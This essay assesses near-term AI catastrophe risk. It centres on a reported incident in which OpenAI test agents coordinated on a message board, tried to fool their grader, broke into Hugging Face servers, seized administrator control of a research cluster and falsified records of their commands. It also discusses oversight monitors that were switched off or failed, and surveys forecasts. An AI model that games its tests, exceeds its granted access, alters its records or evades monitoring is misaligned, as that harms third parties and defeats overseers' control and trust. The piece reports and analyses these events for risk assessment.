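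Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

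Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Early reports assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but METR concludes that they did it mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had without attacking Hugging Face.

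(Words like "concluded" describe what the agents wrote in their chain of thought, the running notes a model produces before it acts. They don't settle whether a machine has beliefs.)

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took control of parts of its internal systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appear to concern similar security tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The break-in was serious for the company but far below any threshold for a national catastrophe.

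Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, although most had stopped running the day before for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the attack on 16 July and said that the company had told the police. The company did not yet know whose AI was responsible. Commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a downloadable Chinese model.

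Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of the earlier warnings it received. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an earlier message board, and agents had reached the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
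| 27 June | Agents were probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Repaired the service, which erased the board, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the shared service's credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

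OpenAI also had software that checks models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the assessment itself, after improving its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and METR's inquiry did not cover safeguards. Staff also have to act on alerts, and when the 27 June alert reached OpenAI's staff two weeks before the attack, they let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

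METR's account has limits too. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. Most were very long, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR caught the model making errors and describing agents' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some records of the commands they ran. The examples METR found were small tests meant to fool the automatic grader, not people, but investigators use the same records.

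### Other systems that acted without permission

OpenAI's incident was one of several. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, malicious software from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. Another 2026 incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

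It is hard to blame these cases on one unusual model or one careless team. But they provide little evidence of how often agents disobey in ordinary use, because many happened in tests where a model was asked to attack something, often with its safeguards off.

### A warning or an accident?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", a sign that AI systems could soon escape their developers' control in more dangerous ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack as a normal accident in Charles Perrow's sense and compares it with the Morris worm of November 1988. The worm was a graduate student's experiment that spread out of control to about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and led to the first national computer emergency response team. The think tank argues that an accident with understandable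 causes is valuable because it lets people prepare for deliberate attacks.

Others see a more ordinary accident, caused by poor containment. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that OpenAI should already have been monitoring whole sequences of an agent's actions instead of judging each step separately. A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI let thousands of agents share a service that it had already seen agents take over, left its best monitoring off, and restarted its tests two days after opening a security investigation. In its later experiments, a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the versions customers get.

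Even a hundredfold drop would leave seven attackers out of 700, and one agent's discovery was enough to give hundreds of others a way into Hugging Face.

Poor containment also can't explain why the agents were trying to get out. The warning reading explains this better, because OpenAI found that complex cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased during training that contributed to the main model, since that training sometimes rewarded this behavior. The Morris worm is a weak comparison because Robert Morris could have corrected it by rewriting a few lines, while OpenAI has to change what its models learn without knowing exactly which parts of training caused the behavior.

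But the agents were trying to get a high test score, which doesn't fit well with the strongest version of the warning either, that they were beginning to seek power for themselves. Some refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents that attacked did not copy themselves to other computers. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout.

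Both readings can be true of July, and they differ mainly in what they predict. If poor containment was the main problem, incidents should become rarer as companies fix their sandboxes and turn on their monitors. If the tendency to cheat grows with training and ability, new incidents should keep getting past better defences. Early evidence favours the warning, because an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September after the company had strengthened its controls. But OpenAI stopped that training run, so its response had apparently improved even though its containment had failed again.

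The September failure is only one case, and companies are looking harder for such behaviour, which will raise the number of cases they find. It seems most likely that weak containment turned a tendency produced by training into an attack on another company. Better containment is worth having whichever explanation is right, but it would be unwise to assume it will keep up with models that are getting better at finding holes in it.

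By the definition used here, the July attack was at most a brief loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but for most of that time OpenAI didn't know, and when it found out it could switch them off. OpenAI reported that the main family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

Agents like these would have to keep working after their developer tried to stop them to cause national harm. They could copy their weights to computers elsewhere, or hide inside the developer's systems and interfere with the tools meant to find them. The second may be closer to happening. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, and METR could not rule out that agents successfully altered their records after its study period ended on 13 July.

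Agents would also have to reach an essential system and keep it out of service, which is much harder than stealing data from an AI company. They would need a reason to do so, but it need not be a desire to cause harm. An agent could, for instance, disable a hospital network because it stood between the agent and its goal. Nobody has established whether the July agents would have gone that far. The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to test whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the scope of its work at OpenAI.

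Governments could make a smaller incident worse by misreading it. Schneier on Security points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it, and that uncertainty could have been dangerous if the target had been a military network.

Competition's role is uncertain. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to add controls unless their rivals do too. That would help explain why the monitors were off, but OpenAI's report describes mistakes and gaps in coverage and does not show that anyone skipped a precaution to stay ahead of Anthropic.

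### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement, the process that Jacob Coxon fears, is a feedback loop in which each better system helps researchers build the next one sooner.

Suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to develop, and each generation lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If every generation requires the same amount of work, the next four take 8, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 months. Suppose also that checking each generation for dangerous behaviour takes three months. By the fifth generation, the check takes longer than development. The developer then has to wait, check less, or start building the next model before it understands the current one.

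The loop may not speed up like this, because research can get harder as the easy improvements run out. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the gains cancel and every generation takes 12 months. If it needs twice as much, development slows down, and the second generation takes 16 months. Some steps are also hard to speed up, since a company still has to wait for new chips and power stations, and for long training runs to finish.

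AI could also speed up safety research, but METR's inquiry suggests that this has a drawback. Its investigators needed AI to cover the material in six days, but they had to trust conclusions they couldn't fully check. A developer with 2.4 months to do three months' work would likewise have to choose between leaving some of it undone and relying on AI work it couldn't fully check.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of that work.

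The two findings can both be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. This estimate is rough because Claude also helps with work that people lead, and some of what it leads may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The 26% figure calls for some caution because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But the rise since February matters more than the level. If the share kept growing at close to that rate, the remaining human work would soon do little to slow development. The share may level off, though, if Claude has taken over the easiest quarter of the work first.

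METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This could be consistent with the September finding, because the pace may have changed in between and the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, which are easier to train on and grade than deciding what to study. The estimate also doesn't show that AI caused the speedup, since Anthropic has had far more money to spend on computing and staff.

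OpenAI reports similar progress. In September, in "Research acceleration", it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target that outsiders have not tested.

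In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", published in September, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, companies are using AI for more of their research, but it isn't getting much better at the parts that limit progress. The same month, Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers take the faster trend seriously. Some of their extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

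The evidence so far shows that AI is doing a fast-growing share of research at the leading companies and probably speeding some of it up. It does not yet show that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Naam's objection is good evidence against the claim that such a feedback loop was already running in September. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because a system could go from needing help on most tasks to needing it on few with little sign beforehand in the overall pace of research.

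Even partly automating AI research could make control harder. A model that leads research needs access to the code, computers and graders that shape its successor. OpenAI's July agents spent days trying to deceive a grader and gained administrator control of a research cluster. If models that behaved the same way did a quarter of a company's research, they could spoil experiments or weaken a safety test just by trying to get a good score. The company would also have less time to notice before it trained the next model.

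## Why do some experts expect no catastrophe soon?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will take decades to transform society even if it learns to improve itself. They made the best-known case against an early catastrophe in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI without a technical breakthrough or drastic new government powers. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is harmless or dull. They call normal AI the median outcome, but they don't give it a probability, and they leave out military AI.

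Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many steps separate a more capable model from any effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to intervene.

### Capability is not use

A company can train a better model in months, but somebody then has to build products with it, and customers have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

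Organizations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have reason to be wary of newer methods. A tool from the software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis in testing, but missed two-thirds of cases on real wards. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

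Programming is a harder test for the theory, because AI has spread fastest there. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He estimates that writing code is only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, checking the result, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, likewise told a meeting of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

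The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. AI companies face even less delay, since nothing stops them from using their newest models in their own research.

Doctors can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without giving it control of the ward. AI faults become dangerous in power grids and transport only when operators trust AI with the controls, so slow adoption is real protection against them. Slow adoption is also a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment.

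Slow adoption does not stop attackers, who need no regulator's approval or new factory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Slow adoption does not stop escaped agents either. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without any customer deciding to use them.

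### Where should the safeguards be?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this can be the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email may contain nothing to show whether the user will use it for marketing or to steal passwords. They would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. A good filter can stop an attacker's fraudulent email whether a person or a machine wrote it.

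They were less worried about AI that acts against its developer's intentions, because they expected organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, its owner would switch it off long before giving it a factory to run. They also thought that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world.

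The attack on Hugging Face counts against both expectations. The agents were trying to get a high test score, and they took access that nobody had granted them. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the harm came before deployment in the usual sense.

Yet the attack supports much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want developers to give each system only the access it needs, monitor it while it runs, and build in automatic shut-offs. OpenAI had left its best monitoring off, so someone who thinks the attack was mainly an accident caused by poor containment can fairly say that the company had not yet properly tried the normal safeguards.

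The deeper disagreement is about how long those remedies will work. AI Futures Project agrees that they help while AI is close to human ability. It compares the problem of controlling much more capable AI to espionage. A spy agency with excellent computer security still has to check that its own staff aren't working for the enemy. Likewise, a developer can't rely on security measures alone and has to make sure the AI isn't trying to get past them.

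Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get far ahead of people who have AI to help them. Their two testable predictions are that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, claims that events are already proving both wrong. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models forecast better than the median member of the public. They still trail the best human forecasters by about 20%, but would match them by mid-2027 on a straight-line projection. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates.

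Neither result is conclusive, because one shows AI only matching people, not outperforming them, and the other involves people changing their minds in a debate, where they give up nothing by doing so. But the forecasting prediction could fail within a few years, and forecasting might then follow the same course as chess. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. According to the critique, that advantage ended around 2013, when the person stopped adding anything.

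### Races that regulation ended

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can make companies reckless. It did so on American steamboats, in mines and in meatpacking, because firms could leave other people to suffer the consequences of poor safety. Regulation then made the firms bear those consequences, and they stopped competing by cutting safety.

These experts cite self-driving cars as a modern example. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

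The accidents behind those failures show the limits of the comparison. An Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Each accident had one victim and an obvious cause. Regulators can learn by trial and error when early errors are small and traceable, but the first engineered epidemic might be large and hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a case where harm was hard to attribute and regulators were slow to act.

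These experts see no straightforward reason for countries to compete by cutting safety, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off anything like the race for nuclear weapons. The comparison fits an unreliable grid controller but not a hacking tool whose victims live abroad, which they treat separately as misuse.

### Do failed prophecies count?

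People have been predicting for about a century that technology will destroy civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces these predictions to the years after the First World War, when writers throughout the West expected increasingly powerful weapons to end civilisation. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived so far, and the article suggests that people may want such prophecies for reasons unrelated to their plausibility. It also acknowledges that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

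That history is a sensible reason to start out doubtful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Surviving historians would count no extinctions whether the chance of nuclear weapons killing everyone during the Cold War was 1% or 30%. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this reason. Near misses are better evidence, and Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983 suggests that luck played some part in avoiding nuclear war.

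Predictions of catastrophe can also turn out wrong because people act on them. Scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the worst of the predicted damage never happened.

The survivorship problem mostly disappears for national catastrophes, because people elsewhere survive to count them, and some have happened. Some writers between the wars predicted that bombers would devastate cities. Palladium notes that they greatly overestimated the strategic effect, but they were right about the bombing, and one American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand. Both disasters far exceeded the threshold of 1,000 deaths without ending civilisation.

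AI Futures Project answers the argument from history with Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a disaster, while "base-raters" replied that very bad outcomes are rare. The growthers were right that time. One example can't show which camp is right more often, and the group more or less admits this by mentioning the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. But base rates are a poor guide when something is visibly growing and people understand how it spreads.

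The argument from history seldom changes anyone's mind. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) suggests that this is because disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed the world before. More data on AI progress won't resolve those disagreements.

### Are the preconditions still missing?

El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, takes a more empirical approach in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), arguing that the standard extinction scenario needs three things nobody had observed: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. Events in 2026 have weakened parts of this argument.

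El Louadi wrote that humans had conceived every major advance and that self-improvement experiments stalled after a cycle or two. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, METR has since judged that AI probably caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. Even that doesn't show that AI self-improvement can keep itself going. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", draws on two case studies. El Louadi's claim still holds, but only because it is limited to "sustained" self-improvement.

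El Louadi also argued that returns on research were falling. Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink. A 16.1-point gain from a score of 44% removes 29% of a model's mistakes, while a 3.6-point gain from 90% removes 36%.

People can disagree about what counts as "strategic awareness." Most people would call the July agents' attempts to fool their grader strategic. But nobody has publicly documented an AI system working over a long period to gain lasting power over people, which is closer to what the extinction scenario requires.

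No one has yet observed lethal misalignment that cannot be corrected, and OpenAI did eventually shut its agents down. But this precondition for catastrophe is almost the same thing as the catastrophe itself, so waiting to see it before preparing would mean preparing too late.

A national catastrophe requires none of the three, since criminals could cause one with an obedient model that never improved itself at all.

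### Defenders have AI too

Fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, find security flaws better than any unaided human and have been free to download for years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they mostly ended up helping defenders, who can run them on their own code before an attacker can. They admit that such transitions cause harm at first. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

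The same pattern may be starting again. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used another AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future expects AI agents to become essential to defence, but warns that these agents may also exceed their limits.

Whether this is enough depends on how quickly each side can act on what it finds. A hospital might take 60 days to install the fix for a newly announced flaw. If criminals need 30 days to build an attack, they have 30 days to use it. If AI cuts their preparation to one day, they have 59. But if AI also helps the hospital install the fix within 20 days, they have only 19, and the hospital is safer than it was before either side had AI. A hospital without the staff to install the fix faster would still be exposed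 for 59 days.

80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* similarly argues that the swarm of escaped agents might have done far more damage had it picked a more important target with weaker security. The article lists later reported attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government health site, none of which caused significant damage. That record is mildly reassuring, but some of these targets, such as the gym's booking site, could fail for a week without anyone dying. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids "will be at real risk".

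### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, takes a position between the two camps. He splits the alarmed view into three predictions for the next few years: AI will automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. He starts from the idea that "crazy things rarely happen", and is broadly sympathetic to sceptics who expect slower self-improvement, less powerful and more uneven AI, and more gradual change.

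But he thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only speed and scale, and that none is decisive. He also credits the alarmed camp for its past predictions. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well.

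Narayanan and Kapoor agree that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were eerily accurate, but say his predictions about society mostly got the direction wrong, as he has conceded. So the alarmed camp has done better at predicting what AI can do, and the sceptics have some evidence that its effects are harder to foresee. A national catastrophe depends on both. The alarmed camp's record on capabilities is a reason to expect dangerous hacking tools early, but it is a much weaker guide to how many people will die when somebody uses them.

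In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a human can. That may be true of AI's effect on jobs, but an AI system could cause a catastrophe by being very good at one or two things. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania prefers market indicators to the claims of people in the industry. Share prices can reflect whether AI is making money, but they won't necessarily reflect a power station's unpatched software.

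Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for deferring to people like Jacob Coxon because they build the technology, while critics such as the linguist Emily Bender struggle to be heard. This is a fair criticism of the coverage and a reason not to rely heavily on any insider's estimate of doom. But it doesn't weaken the evidence from Hugging Face, which doesn't depend on insiders' predictions.

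### What the sceptics do expect

Many sceptics still expect AI to cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and democratic backsliding. They think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival but matter far more than extinction scenarios if AI is a normal technology. El Louadi worries about unemployment and the concentration of computing power, and regards talk of extinction as a distraction from both. Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that he expects AI to bring a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in much less time.

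Some of these harms, such as a lasting slide into authoritarianism, would count as a national catastrophe as defined here. Narayanan and Kapoor would blame the people using the AI and would not expect a slower race between developers to prevent such a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the alarmed camp about the remedy. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they oppose attempts to keep most people from getting powerful AI. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Enforcing restrictions on access would require increasingly intrusive controls over what people may build and publish, and a cheaper way of training models could suddenly make those restrictions ineffective.

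This is a strong case against relying on restriction alone but a weaker one against modest delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. It also doesn't justify confidence about the next few years, because most of the preparation hasn't happened. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the American government is bad at all of this. If the government doesn't improve, they expect it to impose drastic controls anyway, at a higher cost and with worse results.

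## How likely do forecasters think a catastrophe is?

The most useful recent forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the panel began with more than 300 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it weights to represent the United States.

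### What the LEAP panel expects

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts, even though they usually expect slightly slower AI progress. One possible reason is that an accident that kills 50 people doesn't require very advanced AI.

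Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031 and an even chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by each group's probability that the event happens at all (62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters) gives rough odds of 16% and 18% by 2031, and 31% and 35% by 2035.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the forecaster in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an event by 2050 at 90%, 60% and 20%, and the chance that it happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050, at 10%, 25% and 60%. The two medians multiply to 15%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two answers gives 9%, 15% and 12% for 2031, so the true median is 12%.

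Most events that kill 50 people don't kill 1,000, so the odds of a national catastrophe should be lower. How much lower depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. If a disaster with ten times as many deaths is a tenth as common, one in twenty of the events above 50 deaths would also pass 1,000. If it is a third as common, about one in four would. Applying these rates to the 16% and 18% gives a roughly 1% to 4% chance that an AI disaster somewhere in the world will kill at least 1,000 people by 2031. Including events that cost $100 billion without killing many people would raise the estimate, but nobody asked the panel about those separately.

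Forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This focus on infrastructure errors fits Michael Wooldridge's warning about unreliable software better than Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence. The survey closed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some panelists might now give more weight to AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

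The Institute also asked about a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these figures under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference between the rapid-progress and slow-progress scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though the higher estimate is only 1%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

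LEAP does not provide the probabilities of the two scenarios, which would be needed to combine the rows into a weighted average. In 2025 the Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute first reported these answers as probabilities, then corrected itself after readers objected. They are not probabilities because an expert who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even though most of the panel would then be choosing something else.

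The forecasts also depend on what forecasters expect governments to do, so a low forecast that assumes governments will act does not justify inaction. Some panelists thought a global catastrophe unlikely because smaller disasters would first push governments to impose protective rules. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

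### The odds of democratic decline

The Economist Intelligence Unit classes only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert and the median superforecaster expect the number to stay at about two until 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

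These figures imply that each of the eight democracies has, on average, at least about a 7% chance of becoming authoritarian. The expected number that do is at least 0.55 (2 × 0.25, plus 0.05 for the third), or just under 0.07 per democracy. The average would be higher if the calculation included cases in which exactly one democracy becomes authoritarian.

For any one of these countries, losing constitutional government may therefore be a greater danger than an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people. But the forecast runs to 2040, ten years beyond the near term, and AI need not cause all of the decline. The most worried panelists argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

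### Why did another panel give much higher odds?

The 272 experts in the Delphi study that Noetel and colleagues published in June 2026 were far more pessimistic. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they divided 100 points for each risk they knew about among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments take no new precautions specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments take cost-effective ones.

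With business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the results for four of the most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
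| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Noetel and colleagues warn against this calculation. They didn't ask about the combined chance, and the outcomes are probably correlated. A virus engineered with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. So either the risks overlap heavily or the figures are too high.

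Even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the figure for the largest risk. That is higher than the 16% that LEAP's experts implied for a major harm event by 2031, although a major harm event requires only 50 deaths and a catastrophic outcome in the Delphi study requires more than a million. The two estimates are consistent only if the experts were considering different kinds of harm or different circumstances.

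Part of the difference comes from the severity scale. LEAP's question concerns a single event, but the Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, including environmental damage, loss of privacy and the collapse of democratic norms, and an outcome could count as catastrophic on any of them. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. Such losses can add up to $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. The scale's levels also aren't equivalent across kinds of harm. Noetel and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

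The choice of panel probably affected the estimates too. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to accept. Others nominated themselves. Experts rated only risks in their own areas, which may be the ones that worry them most. Just nine worked for frontier AI companies. Noetel and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

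The question format and the way the researchers summarised the answers may have raised the figures further. Psychologists have found that people who divide points among several options tend towards an even split. An expert who had no idea what would happen and gave each of the five levels 20 points would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The researchers also reported means, whereas LEAP reports medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot. If eight experts say 5% and two say 65%, the median is 5% but the mean is 17%.

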